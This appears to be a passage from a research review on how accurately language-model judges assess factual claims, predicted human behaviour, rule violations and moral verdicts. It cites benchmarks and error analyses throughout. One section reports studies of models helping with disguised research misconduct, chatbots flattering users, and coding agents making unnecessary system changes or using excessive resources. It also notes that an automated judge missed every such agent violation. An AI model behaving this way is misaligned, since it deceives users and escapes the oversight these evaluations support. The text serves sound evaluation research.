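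The F1 of 0.69 therefore partly measures how far the judge shares the experts' leniency. Overall, the judge agreed with the experts 74% of the time. If 60% of such disputes on the test set were resolved in the judge's favor, that would rise to about 86%. This figure is optimistic because it counts every ambiguous claim as a success for the judge. The test set could also have supplied only about 60 such disputes, so most of the reviewed cases must have come from other claims. The review covered only disputes, so it could not reveal mistakes that the judge and the experts both made.

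These error rates probably don't apply to ordinary claims. When Wilde and colleagues used the judge to compare four chatbots, it labeled between 0.85% and 4.3% of the chatbots' claims false. If it had rejected 27% of true claims, as it did in the test, it would have flagged far more, so the test claims were probably much harder than ordinary ones.

Small error rates add up over a long answer. Claude Opus 4.7's answers contained 17 claims on average. The judge called only 4.3% of these claims false, but it called at least one false in 41% of the answers. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one claim in 16% of answers that contain 17 true claims.

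Experts can also miss errors on questions that have a clear answer. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. The claims they checked included hidden test items with known answers, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the test items contained a planted error, so the result mainly shows how easily careful readers miss errors.

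The specialists then reviewed cases where a model's answer conflicted with the current label, along with the model's evidence. After four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. Some of the gain may come from seeing the claims again, but people also seem to be better at weighing a specific objection than at finding every error unaided. The forum could similarly show moderators its judge's evidence along with the verdict.

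Huang and colleagues also built a checker that reads whole documents, and it beat SAFE by 27.5 points on their benchmark. Short snippets are probably not enough for claims that draw on several papers. The size of the lead is less certain, because checkers of this kind also helped revise the benchmark's labels.

### Central claims and longer sources

Niwa and colleagues studied how a judge's score depends on the claims and evidence it receives. Their benchmark has 1,913 Japanese claims, taken from chatbots' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against pages from approved websites and recorded whether it answered the question directly. For example, for the question "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", a claim about the price of the call counts as central, and one about hospital fees counts as supplementary.

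All six judges were less accurate on central claims than on supplementary ones, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant for only three judges, but it matters because an error in the main answer usually does more harm than one in a side remark. Supplementary claims outnumber central ones by about 2.5 to 1, so they count for more in the overall score. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but only 67.0% on central claims, against 70.7% for GPT-5.1. Central claims may be harder because of how the questions were chosen, since the direct answer usually concerns the point that had misled people.

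The form of the evidence also made a large difference. These are the macro F1 scores when the judges saw only the claim and the evidence:

| Evidence given to the judge | Four open models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44–0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The passage that settles the claim | 0.69–0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| A longer extract from the same page | 0.57–0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
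| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46–0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Every judge did best with the deciding passage alone. The open models lost more when they had to choose among pages, but the two commercial models lost almost nothing. Real searches are harder, because Niwa and colleagues always included the deciding passage among the extracts. A test that supplies only this passage would make the six judges look similar and overstate how well the weaker ones would do with a search engine.

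### Which claims people submit

The share of claims a judge calls true depends on what people ask it to check. Users of the social network X can ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected such requests from January and February 2026. Grok gave a true-or-false verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4% of them true. Only 8% of the verdicts were "true" in a dataset covering 39 professional fact-checking organizations.

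This doesn't show that Grok is more lenient, because professionals choose which claims to check and mostly choose ones that turn out to be false, whereas Grok answers whatever users send it. Wisconsin Watch, a news organization in the same dataset, answers readers' questions and called 73.7% of the claims it checked true. In a fair comparison, Grok and the professionals would judge the same posts. Wack and Warren cite an earlier study of 188 posts in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Because the professionals agreed with each other so little, Grok's similar rate of agreement with them is weak evidence that it was right.

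How far to trust a "true" verdict also depends on the share of claims that are true, just as the precision of the forum's judge depended on the share of insults. If a judge is right about 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones, 80% of its "true" verdicts are correct when half the claims are true, but only about a quarter are correct when 8% of the claims are true.

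## Judging what people would do, want or suffer

The test propositions of Kim and colleagues depend largely on predictions about what people would do or want, such as whether drivers would ignore an overused siren or whether the person affected would consent. Researchers can't look up the answers, as they could check council minutes to see whether a library closed, so they test language models on surveys and experiments whose results are known.

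### Average effects

An experiment usually compares people who receive some treatment, such as a message or a payment, with people who don't. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is the treatment effect. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to the materials from 70 survey experiments, which had 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ones, at least as high as the correlation human forecasters achieved.

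A high correlation shows that larger predictions tend to go with larger effects, but not that the predictions are the right size. A model that predicted twice the true size of every effect would still have a correlation of 1. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) cites earlier simulations that got the direction and ranking of effects right but inflated their size.

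Models have also had trouble with effects that depend on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 replicated 154 psychology experiments. It recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Ethical tests often require predicting interactions. For example, pushing into traffic is safe where drivers expect it and dangerous elsewhere, so a judge that predicts only the average effect will be wrong about some places.

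Field experiments, which take place in everyday settings, are closer to the siren case than surveys are. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported about 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments. But a model's training data may include accounts of a published experiment, in which case its answer is partly recall rather than prediction.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, dealt with this by using only results released after each model's reported knowledge cutoff. The models forecast the size of each effect from the researchers' published plans, without web access. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers released since May 2026.

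Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much an outcome varies between people. If the number of comments that forum members write each month has an SD of 10, an effect of 0.1 SD is one comment. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, or about half a comment in this example. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082 SD.

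These errors are small partly because most of the effects were small. The root mean square, which gives large values extra weight, was about 0.20 SD for the effects and about 0.15 SD for the forecast errors. Some of that error is chance variation in the experiments, which no forecaster could predict. After Vivalt subtracted this variation where the data allowed, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 62% lower than if it had always predicted no effect.

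The model tended to overstate effects only slightly. A line fitted through its forecasts and the reported results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean that effects were on average as large as forecast. Five of the six models were also reasonably calibrated, since their 80% ranges contained the result 75% to 83% of the time. Errors were larger when the ranges were wider, so an operator could use the width of a range to decide which predictions to check. Repeating a request changed GPT-6 Astra's forecasts by only 0.011 SD on average.

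This is the best evidence so far that a judge can predict what people would do. But it comes from studies with detailed plans, and Vivalt could match only about a tenth of the 14,103 original questions closely enough to a usable result. Studies with longer descriptions also tended to get better forecasts, whereas a test proposition about sirens is usually a single sentence.

### Words, actions and groups

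People don't always do what they say they would, so asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft, as Kim and colleagues suggested, may not show how they would act. Li and Ji tested whether models distinguish what people say from what they do. They had three small models answer as 59,508 participants in a climate experiment in 62 countries. The models predicted people's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and whether they would take part in an environmental action.

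The models' answers looked realistic, with an average error per person only 7% larger than that of two regression models trained on human answers. But their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large, at roughly 9 percentage points against 4.4. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, the effect estimates got worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. An operator who checks only whether simulated answers are realistic could therefore choose a model or prompt that estimates treatment effects poorly.

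Actions were much harder to predict than attitudes. Belief in climate change correlated with action at just 0.11 among the human participants, but at 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers. The model seems to have overestimated how much people act on their beliefs. When Li and Ji reversed the persuasive content of three messages, the predicted attitudes generally shifted in the expected direction, but the predicted actions followed no consistent pattern. Larger and newer models may well do better.

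People also influence each other, which matters when a claim is about what would happen if everyone did something. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate groups discussing foreign-policy decisions. One experiment described the same choice in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six group comparisons.

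That is encouraging but weak evidence. Six coin tosses would give at least five matches about 11% of the time. Discussion also made little difference to the effects in the original human experiments, so a model could do well by treating a group as a collection of individuals. The siren case, however, depends on the reactions of others, because a driver ignores the siren only after hearing too many sirens.

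### What a particular person wants

A good average is enough for the siren question because it is about drivers in general, but the autonomy test may depend on whether one particular person consents.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each person's answer to a survey question into the average answer and that person's deviation from it. Suppose forum members rate how much they would mind being called an idiot, and the average is 70 out of 100. A thick-skinned member who answers 20 has a deviation of −50. A model that predicts 70 for everybody may have a small average error, but it has not learned how this member differs from the average.

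Ahn and colleagues found that models mostly do this. Across four datasets, the models' predictions accounted for 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in people's deviations, and predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than the models in all four. In three of the datasets, the simulated answers were also too alike, typically with 49% to 63% of the human spread.

People's answers vary from day to day, so no model could predict the deviations perfectly. To find out how much was predictable, Ahn and colleagues used a survey that asked the same people the same questions twice. The model accounted for only 5.3% of the variation in deviations, although about 61% was stable. Most of the stable part came from people's views on particular questions, not a general habit of giving high or low answers. The model recovered about a tenth of these views, while people's own earlier answers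 recovered 58%.

More training data can help a model match the overall distribution of people's answers without helping it predict what each person would say. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected responses from 210 experiments and trained a model on 170 of them. On studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the overall distribution of answers 26% better than the original model's did. But when Ahn and colleagues tested its predictions for individuals, they got the 1.8% figure, the lowest of the four. In another dataset, further training raised the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, yet the model recovered less than half as much of people's particular views as before.

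Models can also rely too heavily on a person's group. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models people's demographic details and asked how those people would answer questions from two large surveys. In the US survey, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Such stereotyping can occur even when a model's answers are too alike, because if it gives nearly the same answer for everyone in a group, the group will seem to explain almost all the variation.

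The models reproduced the overall distribution of US answers well when asked for probabilities, but none predicted individuals' answers better than a simple table of how people with the same demographics had answered. On questions about values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the table. The comparison slightly favors the table, because it contains real answers to the same questions. No such table exists for questions that no survey has asked, which is when a judge would be most useful.

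In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models with detailed information about each person predicted about as well as an ordinary machine-learning method trained on some 75 human responses. As a rough guide, then, a forum that can survey 75 members has little reason to simulate them. When it needs someone's consent, it should ask them, because a correct prediction that they would agree is not their agreement.

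### Impossible or merely improbable

A judge applying the generalization test has to decide whether a world where everyone adopted a plan would be impossible or merely improbable. It must not reject the plan just because that world would be strange.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of sentences that differ by one word. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from an explorer, which is unlikely but possible, or from a brake, which is impossible. The researchers checked which sentence each model gave a higher probability. They used base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further to answer questions.

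The models did fairly well when the possible event was also typical. But when the possible event was unusual and the impossible sentence contained a word that suited the topic, as "brake" suits a sentence about a car, every model performed at or below chance. Larger models were no better, and in one model family, performance never rose above chance during training.

These results don't show that a prompted judge would make the same mistake. A model can give a sentence a high probability because its words often occur together, and still answer "no" when asked whether the event is possible. The study also covered only impossible events in which an object does something that requires a living being. It is harder to judge whether a siren could still save time after years of overuse, because there is no grammatical clue to the answer. Still, the experiment suggests checking a judge by replacing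 familiar words with unrelated ones. If the verdict changes, the judge may be responding to the topic rather than to what could happen.

### Splitting a moral question into factual ones

Some researchers have a model answer factual sub-questions before giving a moral verdict, so they can see which facts it gets wrong. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) examines when people think it is acceptable to break a rule. In one case, a summer camp bans "cannonball" jumps into the pool because the noise would distract the children in the art tent. Most people would still let a child jump in to escape a bee.

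Jin and colleagues asked InstructGPT, a model from 2022, a series of questions about the purpose of a rule, whether a given action would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. The model then used its answers to decide whether breaking the rule was acceptable. The researchers scored this verdict by whether it matched most people's opinion, and scored three kinds of sub-question separately.

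| Sub-question | F1, random answers | F1, InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm would the action do? | 35.2 | 55.0 |
| How much benefit would it bring? | 27.5 | 44.2 |
| Does it fit the purpose of the rule? | 41.5 | 36.6 |

The model was worst at the question about purpose and did no better on it than random answers. Asking the sub-questions still raised the F1 of its final verdicts from 53.9 to 64.5, though accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 66.1%. The questions probably helped by making the model consider exceptions. Without them, nearly all its errors came from sticking to the rule, and with them about two thirds did. Better verdicts therefore don't prove that the facts behind them are right.

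InstructGPT also had trouble judging who would suffer and how much. When it explained its verdicts without the sub-questions, it left out 38.5% of the people affected, such as those who would wait longer if someone cut in line. Jin and colleagues also asked the model how much money someone would want to put up with various things. Its estimates were fairly good for everyday actions. For damage to a neighbour's property, such as painting over a daughter's mural, its average error on a logarithmic scale was two and a half times as large. The researchers suggest that it had difficulty estimating losses such as sentimental value, which a judge would need for the utility test.

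Kwon and colleagues (2023) used a language model to extract the relevant features of a case and a separate model of moral judgement to reach the verdict. This separation makes it easier to tell whether a bad verdict came from a wrong fact or from weighing the facts wrongly. It doesn't make the extracted facts any more accurate, so the operator still has to check them.

### What if everyone did that?

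Simple arithmetic can settle some claims about what would happen if everyone acted alike. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) simulated five fishers sharing a lake. The fish they leave double each month, up to a limit of 100 tons. If the lake holds h tons and the fishers together take x, the stock doesn't shrink as long as 2(h − x) ≥ h, so they can take up to half.

Suppose everyone takes 8 tons a month, and one fisher plans to take 13 to earn more.

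| Fishers taking 13 tons | Total catch | Stock next month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 tons | 100 tons | The lake stays full |
| 2 | 50 tons | 100 tons | The lake stays full |
| 3 | 55 tons | 90 tons | The fish run out in the fourth month |
| 5 | 65 tons | 70 tons | The fish run out in the third month |

The plan fails the generalization test because if all five fishers want to earn more and act on it, they soon can't catch 13 tons each. A judge that considers only this fisher's effect on the lake would find no problem, since one extra catch harms nobody.

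The answer also depends on who counts as "everyone". *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on people's moral judgements that described a lake with 20 vacationers and a powerful new fishing hook. Fewer than three users would do no harm, and more than seven would certainly wipe out the fish. The paper argues that we should ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to use the hook. If we asked instead what would happen if everyone actually used it, the same reasoning would make it wrong to become a dentist, since society would collapse if everybody did.

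If only two vacationers want the hook, the lake survives even when both feel free to use it, so a judge that imagines all 20 using it would get this case wrong. If ten want it, the lake collapses. If five want it, the right answer is that the story doesn't give enough evidence to tell whether the lake survives.

Levine and colleagues turned the idea into a formula for the probability that a person finds the action acceptable:

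P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

U(n) is the total welfare if n people act, and nᵢ is the number who would act if they felt free to. The constant τ sets how strongly welfare affects the judgement, and β sets which way people lean when the two outcomes are about equally good. In a system like the one by Kwon and colleagues, a language model could read nᵢ and the harm threshold from a description, and the formula could then compute the judgement. An error in either number could reverse that judgement.

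Piatti and colleagues tested models on calculations of this kind. Each model had 150 problems in which it had to work out the largest sustainable catch if everyone took the same amount. Models that did better on these problems kept their simulated resources going for longer, and accuracy explained 76% of the variation in survival time. Telling the models that stocks would fall if everyone exceeded the sustainable limit extended survival by four months on average. But that message included the correct limit, so the improvement doesn't show that the models could work it out.

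The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and this arithmetic should be easy for current ones. Predicting how people would react is harder, because no formula predicts when drivers will start ignoring sirens. No published study seems to have measured how often a judge is right about such claims, and the work on surveys and experiments doesn't measure it either, since it covers only treatments that researchers tried. One could test this by choosing practices that are about to spread through a whole population, recording a judge's forecasts beforehand, as Vivalt did for experiments, and comparing them with what people then do.

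## Judging whether a rule has been broken

Rules look easier to judge than predictions, because an operator can give the judge both the rule and the text it applies to. Suppose the forum spells out its rule, so that a comment breaks it by disparaging a personal characteristic such as race or religion, threatening someone, or using obscene language. It is then tempting to argue as follows:

1. A comment breaks the rule exactly when it has at least one of these features.
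2. A model can learn to detect each feature about as well as people do.
3. A model that reports a violation whenever it finds a feature will therefore judge violations about as well as people do.

Kim and colleagues similarly use a model to determine whether a test proposition is true and a principle to determine the verdict.

### The same items, two questions

Balagopalan and colleagues tested this argument with four invented rules. Each rule listed three features, and any one of them was enough for a violation.

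| Item | Features that break the rule | Extra violations when people were asked about features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school dress code) | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| Meal (school policy) | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
| Dog (apartment building) | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15–20 points |
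| Comment (online forum) | Negative remarks about a sensitive characteristic; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

The researchers collected 2,000 items for each rule, choosing ones that arguably had at least one of the features. Two groups labelled the items, with 20 people from each group labelling each item. The first group never saw the rule and said only whether each feature was present. If a person reported any feature, the researchers counted that as a verdict of "violation". The second group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then said which features justified their answer.

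The group that answered questions about features produced more violations than the other group under all four rules. If the argument were sound, both groups would have produced them equally often.

The paper also gives larger figures, about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs, which average the size of each item's gap regardless of direction. These figures overstate the effect because, with only 20 people in each group, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 8 to 13 points on items that 10% to 50% of people consider violations.

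The gap was statistically significant for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. A test at the usual 5% level can flag that many comments by chance, so the experiment doesn't show which particular comments people judge differently. The small average shift across all the comments is still well established. Significant gaps were more common on borderline items. The gap was significant for 63% of the meals where at least 20% of the answers about features pointed the other way.

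Mistaken answers could explain part of the gap, because a person who answers three questions has three chances to say "yes" by mistake. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, 14% of items with none of the features will still count as violations. But such mistakes can't explain the whole gap, since people who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. They might have adjusted those reports to fit a verdict they had already given, so the researchers reversed the order of the questions for a sample of items. The verdicts did not change significantly.

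The rule may also have given people useful context, since the same outfit can seem revealing in an office and modest at a party. To test this, the researchers told a third group what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", without showing them the rule. This group's answers still differed significantly from the direct verdicts. For comments, adding context raised the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it violated the rule, made no significant difference.

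The gap between the two kinds of label also appeared in models trained on them. Balagopalan and colleagues trained some models on verdicts built from features and others on direct verdicts, then compared both with people's direct verdicts on new items. The models trained on features were less accurate and raised more false alarms. On average, training on features reduced accuracy as much as adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. On comments, switching to direct verdicts improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model.

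This comparison treats the direct verdicts as correct, so it shows how much the choice of question matters but not which question is better. The choice affects real systems such as Perspective API, which the researchers say uses factual labels to enforce rules.

### Which premise fails

The premise that a rule is broken exactly when certain features are present may be wrong, because people also consider what the rule is for. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people about stories in which a rule's wording and purpose could conflict. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man's well-trained guide dog violates the wording but not the purpose, while a naughty monkey does the reverse. Both wording and purpose affected whether people said that someone had broken the rule.

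The four language models in the same experiment, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, also responded to both, even in stories written after their training data ended. A prompted judge can therefore take a rule's purpose into account, unlike a checklist of features. But the answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus varied only about half as much as people's, so asking such a judge repeatedly would make borderline cases look more settled than they are.

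A rule's purpose may explain some of the leniency towards meals and dogs, because a dog can be fairly large and still suit an apartment. However, telling people the purpose made no significant difference to the features they reported for those two rules.

The premise about detecting features is probably the weaker one, because features such as "large" have no sharp boundary. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations. Wrongly calling a dog large only misdescribes it, but wrongly finding a violation could harm its owner. A person who wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes low should answer "yes" only if the probability that "yes" is correct exceeds

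t = a / (a + b)

where a is the cost of a wrong "yes" and b is the cost of a wrong "no". If the two mistakes are equally bad, t is 50%. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, t is 67%. Someone who is 60% sure that a dog counts as large would then call it large but would not report a violation.

On this explanation, the argument uses "large" in two senses. People who apply the rule look for dogs large enough to justify a finding against the owner, but the model has learned to detect any dog that people would describe as large. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not vary the consequences of a mistake. If the explanation is right, an operator could close much of the gap by requiring stronger evidence of a feature before reporting a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend asking people directly whether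 the rule was broken, at least for the labels in the test set.

### Is the lenient verdict correct?

Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether the people who judged violations were right to be lenient or misapplied a clear rule. They treat the direct verdict as arguably the correct one for a system meant to reproduce human judgement, but they don't claim it is the right way to judge. They point out that many institutions don't establish the facts first and then apply the rule. Juries, for example, usually give a verdict without reporting what they found to be true.

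An experiment with professional judges shows why human verdicts are not automatically the better standard. In the case they were given, a passenger is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court sets her damages for pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. Some versions of the case use a strict rule that picks the state where the accident happened, while others use a looser standard that picks the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Precedent suggests that this is the state where both people live.

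In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave this case to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result every time. The 61 US federal judges in the original experiment reached it 52% of the time.

Legal realists would reply that good judges sometimes depart from the letter of the law for the sake of justice or sound policy. Posner and Saran take this seriously, and add that the looser standard may have given the judges legitimate discretion. In an earlier experiment about war crimes, judges favoured sympathetic defendants. When Posner and Saran repeated it with language models in *Judge AI* (2026), the models disregarded sympathy. But in the accident case, sympathy made no difference to the judges either, so their departures from the law look more like random variation than mercy.

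The leniency that Balagopalan and colleagues found is different. It was consistent, so it is unlikely to be noise, but it could still be wrong. The labellers were crowd workers from the United States and Canada with no authority over any school's dress code. On the forum, the correct verdict depends on what the people in charge of the rule intend. If they mean the list of features literally, the factual verdict is correct, and any leniency should come in the choice of penalty. If they want doubtful comments to stay up, the lenient verdict is correct.

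### How well language models apply written standards

A prompted language model can judge directly whether a text breaks a written rule. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a design code for chatbots, whose requirements include not flattering users and not pretending to have a human life. On 90 chatbot replies, the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). In a second study, with 20 replies for each of nine requirements, the corresponding agreement rates were 82.2% and 86.7%.

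In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) had judges decide whether models helped with research misconduct, such as inventing missing data, or refused. They also included legitimate requests. Three people checked a sample of 1,000 responses, of which 997 had usable labels. GPT-5.5 matched the human majority on 90.8% of these, with a kappa of 0.857.

That kappa is too high. Legitimate requests made up a fifth of the sample and had their own pair of labels. The judge's instructions specified which pair to use, so it could not confuse the two pairs, but keeping them separate still raised kappa. For the misconduct requests alone, a rough calculation gives 89% agreement and a kappa of about 0.77.

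*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) studied coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands. Judges searched the agents' logs for violations such as unnecessary changes to the computer's set-up, and three people labelled 200 of the runs. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2026), GPT-4o, an older model, scored simulated conversations on emotionally and ethically sensitive subjects, and three annotators scored 70 of them.

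In all four studies, the judge did much better on some standards than on others. The figures below show its agreement with people, except in the last row, which gives correlations.

| What the judge read | An easier question | A harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | Did the chatbot claim to have a human life? (97.5%) | Did it flatter the user? (70%) |
| Responses to disguised requests for misconduct | Did the model help, when the user wanted a finished product? (96.5%) | Did it help, when the user wanted advice? (77.7%) |
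| Coding agents' logs | Did the agent read exactly the required files? (96.5%) | Did it do everything the task required? (72%) |
| Sensitive conversations | Did the chatbot show empathy? (0.65) | Did it handle ethical risks well? (0.34) |

The judge can answer most of the easier questions by finding a specific passage in the text. For example, a chatbot that mentions its childhood has claimed a human life, whatever else it writes. To recognize flattery, however, the judge has to compare the praise with what the user's message deserved. People did this well, with pairs of annotators agreeing on 18 of the 20 replies, but three different model judges agreed with them only 65% to 70% of the time. Twenty replies are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap suggests that a standard can be clear to people and still hard for a model.

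The misconduct requests show the same contrast. One disguised request asks how to write up an unfinished experiment so that it doesn't weaken the paper's story. A more heavily disguised version asks the model to work out the missing final row of the results table. The judge did far better on responses to the second version despite the heavier disguise, probably because a model either produces the row or doesn't, whereas advice can help a little, or help with something slightly different. People also found responses to the less disguised requests harder to judge. All three annotators agreed on only 77% of them, compared with 94% of the responses to the more heavily disguised requests.

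Standards are also hard to apply when the judge must combine evidence spread over a long text. To decide whether a coding agent has completed its task, the judge must follow every action in the log and work out their combined result. Identifying which files the agent read is easier, even though they may also appear anywhere in the log, because the judge can search for each file name separately.

Do and colleagues also report that their main judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with people on 92.5% of runs about damage to the agent's computing environment and 93.5% about excessive use of resources, with kappas of −0.01 and −0.02. The researchers attribute the low kappas to the rarity of violations, which does depress kappa, but the judge also missed every violation of these two kinds that the human majority found. It disagreed with the majority on only 15 of the 200 runs about the environment and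 on 13 about resources. With so few disagreements and so many clean runs, kappa can fall below zero only if the two never flagged the same run. The majority found at most 14 violations of the first kind and 12 of the second, so the results might look better on a larger sample, but the high agreement is no evidence that the judge can catch such violations.

Deng and colleagues urge caution about using such judges for fine-grained ethical judgements, and suggest that people also agree less about these. Their data don't support that explanation, because the annotators were slightly more consistent about ethical guidance (0.69 on a reliability scale with a maximum of 1) than about respectful tone (0.68). The judge's correlation with them was only 0.34 for guidance, compared with 0.54 for tone. It did almost as badly on whether replies were specific and engaging (0.38), so the difficulty is not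 limited to ethics. Newer models may do better.

When a standard is hard to apply, the choice of judge can matter as much as the wording of the rule. The design code for chatbots forbids "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. Given the same instructions and the same replies, Claude Opus 4.6 found hooks in 49.3% of the replies and GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3%. Opus 4.6 agreed with the annotators more often, but the researchers had revised the instructions until its verdicts matched their own reading. Changing the judge barely affected the ranking of the chatbots, but it raised the overall violation rate of one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, from 28.5% to 41.2%. A forum that replaces its judge may therefore enforce a rule more strictly or more loosely, even if the wording stays the same.

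## Judging right and wrong directly

An operator can also skip the rules and factual questions and ask the judge directly whether an act is wrong. Kim and colleagues designed their method to avoid this question, but other researchers have trained and tested models on moral verdicts for years. More recently, they have also scored the models' reasoning for those verdicts.

### Delphi and ETHICS

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. They found that the language models of the time had a "promising but incomplete" ability to predict basic moral judgements. The commonsense scenarios leave out divisive subjects such as mercy killing, so most people would accept the labels. But a high score is little evidence of how well a model judges cases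 on which people disagree.

Delphi was a much larger attempt. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million examples from existing datasets, including part of ETHICS. Most of the examples came from Social Chemistry, a set of 292,000 rules of thumb that crowd workers wrote about situations from sources such as Reddit and an advice column. One rule is that it's rude to run a blender at 5am. The researchers turned these rules into over 1.4 million examples by adding context, rephrasing them as questions and reversing their verdicts, so the number of separate judgements is much smaller than 1.7 million.

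Delphi's best-known accuracy figure is 92.8%, the share of its free-text answers that at least two of three crowd workers found plausible, averaged over two types of question. When Delphi had to classify acts as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, it matched the label 80.4% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 40.6%. Counting "good" and "discretionary" as the same answer raised Delphi's accuracy to 93.5%. GPT-3, a general model without Delphi's training, scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with 30.

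Scores on ETHICS can understate how accurately a model judges single scenarios. On the justice questions, a model gets credit only if it correctly judges all four slightly different versions of a scenario. After training on 100 of these questions, Delphi got 55.6% of the groups of four right. If its errors were independent, that would require about 86% accuracy on single scenarios. Guessing would get 6% of the groups right. This scoring is useful because a model can't pass by reacting to a word that all four versions share.

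Delphi still made errors that no sensible person would make. It called genocide wrong but accepted it "if it creates jobs", probably because creating jobs usually appears in descriptions of good acts. So a judge with a high average score on everyday cases can still get the clearest cases wrong.

### Predicting opinion and knowing what is right

The main objection to Delphi is that its labels record only what some people think about right and wrong, and Hume argued that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is" alone. The researchers themselves say Delphi mainly reflects the moral views of the United States in the 21st century.

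Jiang and colleagues reply that they were describing people's moral beliefs, not telling anyone how to act. They also argue that people have not agreed on general moral principles, so scientists who built principles into a machine would be imposing their own.

Jiang and colleagues model this approach on a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a theorist collects many people's judgements of particular cases and looks for the patterns behind them. They think it is useful whether or not there are objective moral truths, because refining common opinion may lead towards any that exist and otherwise still gives a coherent picture of what people believe. Rawls later added that theory must sometimes overrule common opinion, since many people can share a prejudice. Jiang and colleagues accept this and would like to combine learned judgements with principles of justice.

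The reply fairly describes what the researchers were trying to do, but not everything they did. They tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, and counted every disagreement as an error. The error rate was 1.3% overall and 6.1% for statements about groups defined by wealth or class. The test assumes that everyone has these rights, so it doesn't measure what people believe. Rewording the statements to say that a group *should have* the right cut the error rate to 0.2%, so some of the original errors may have been accurate descriptions of an unjust world. The public had sent Delphi over four million queries, and its answers also hide the distinction from users, because they read "It's wrong" rather than "Most of our crowd workers would call this wrong".

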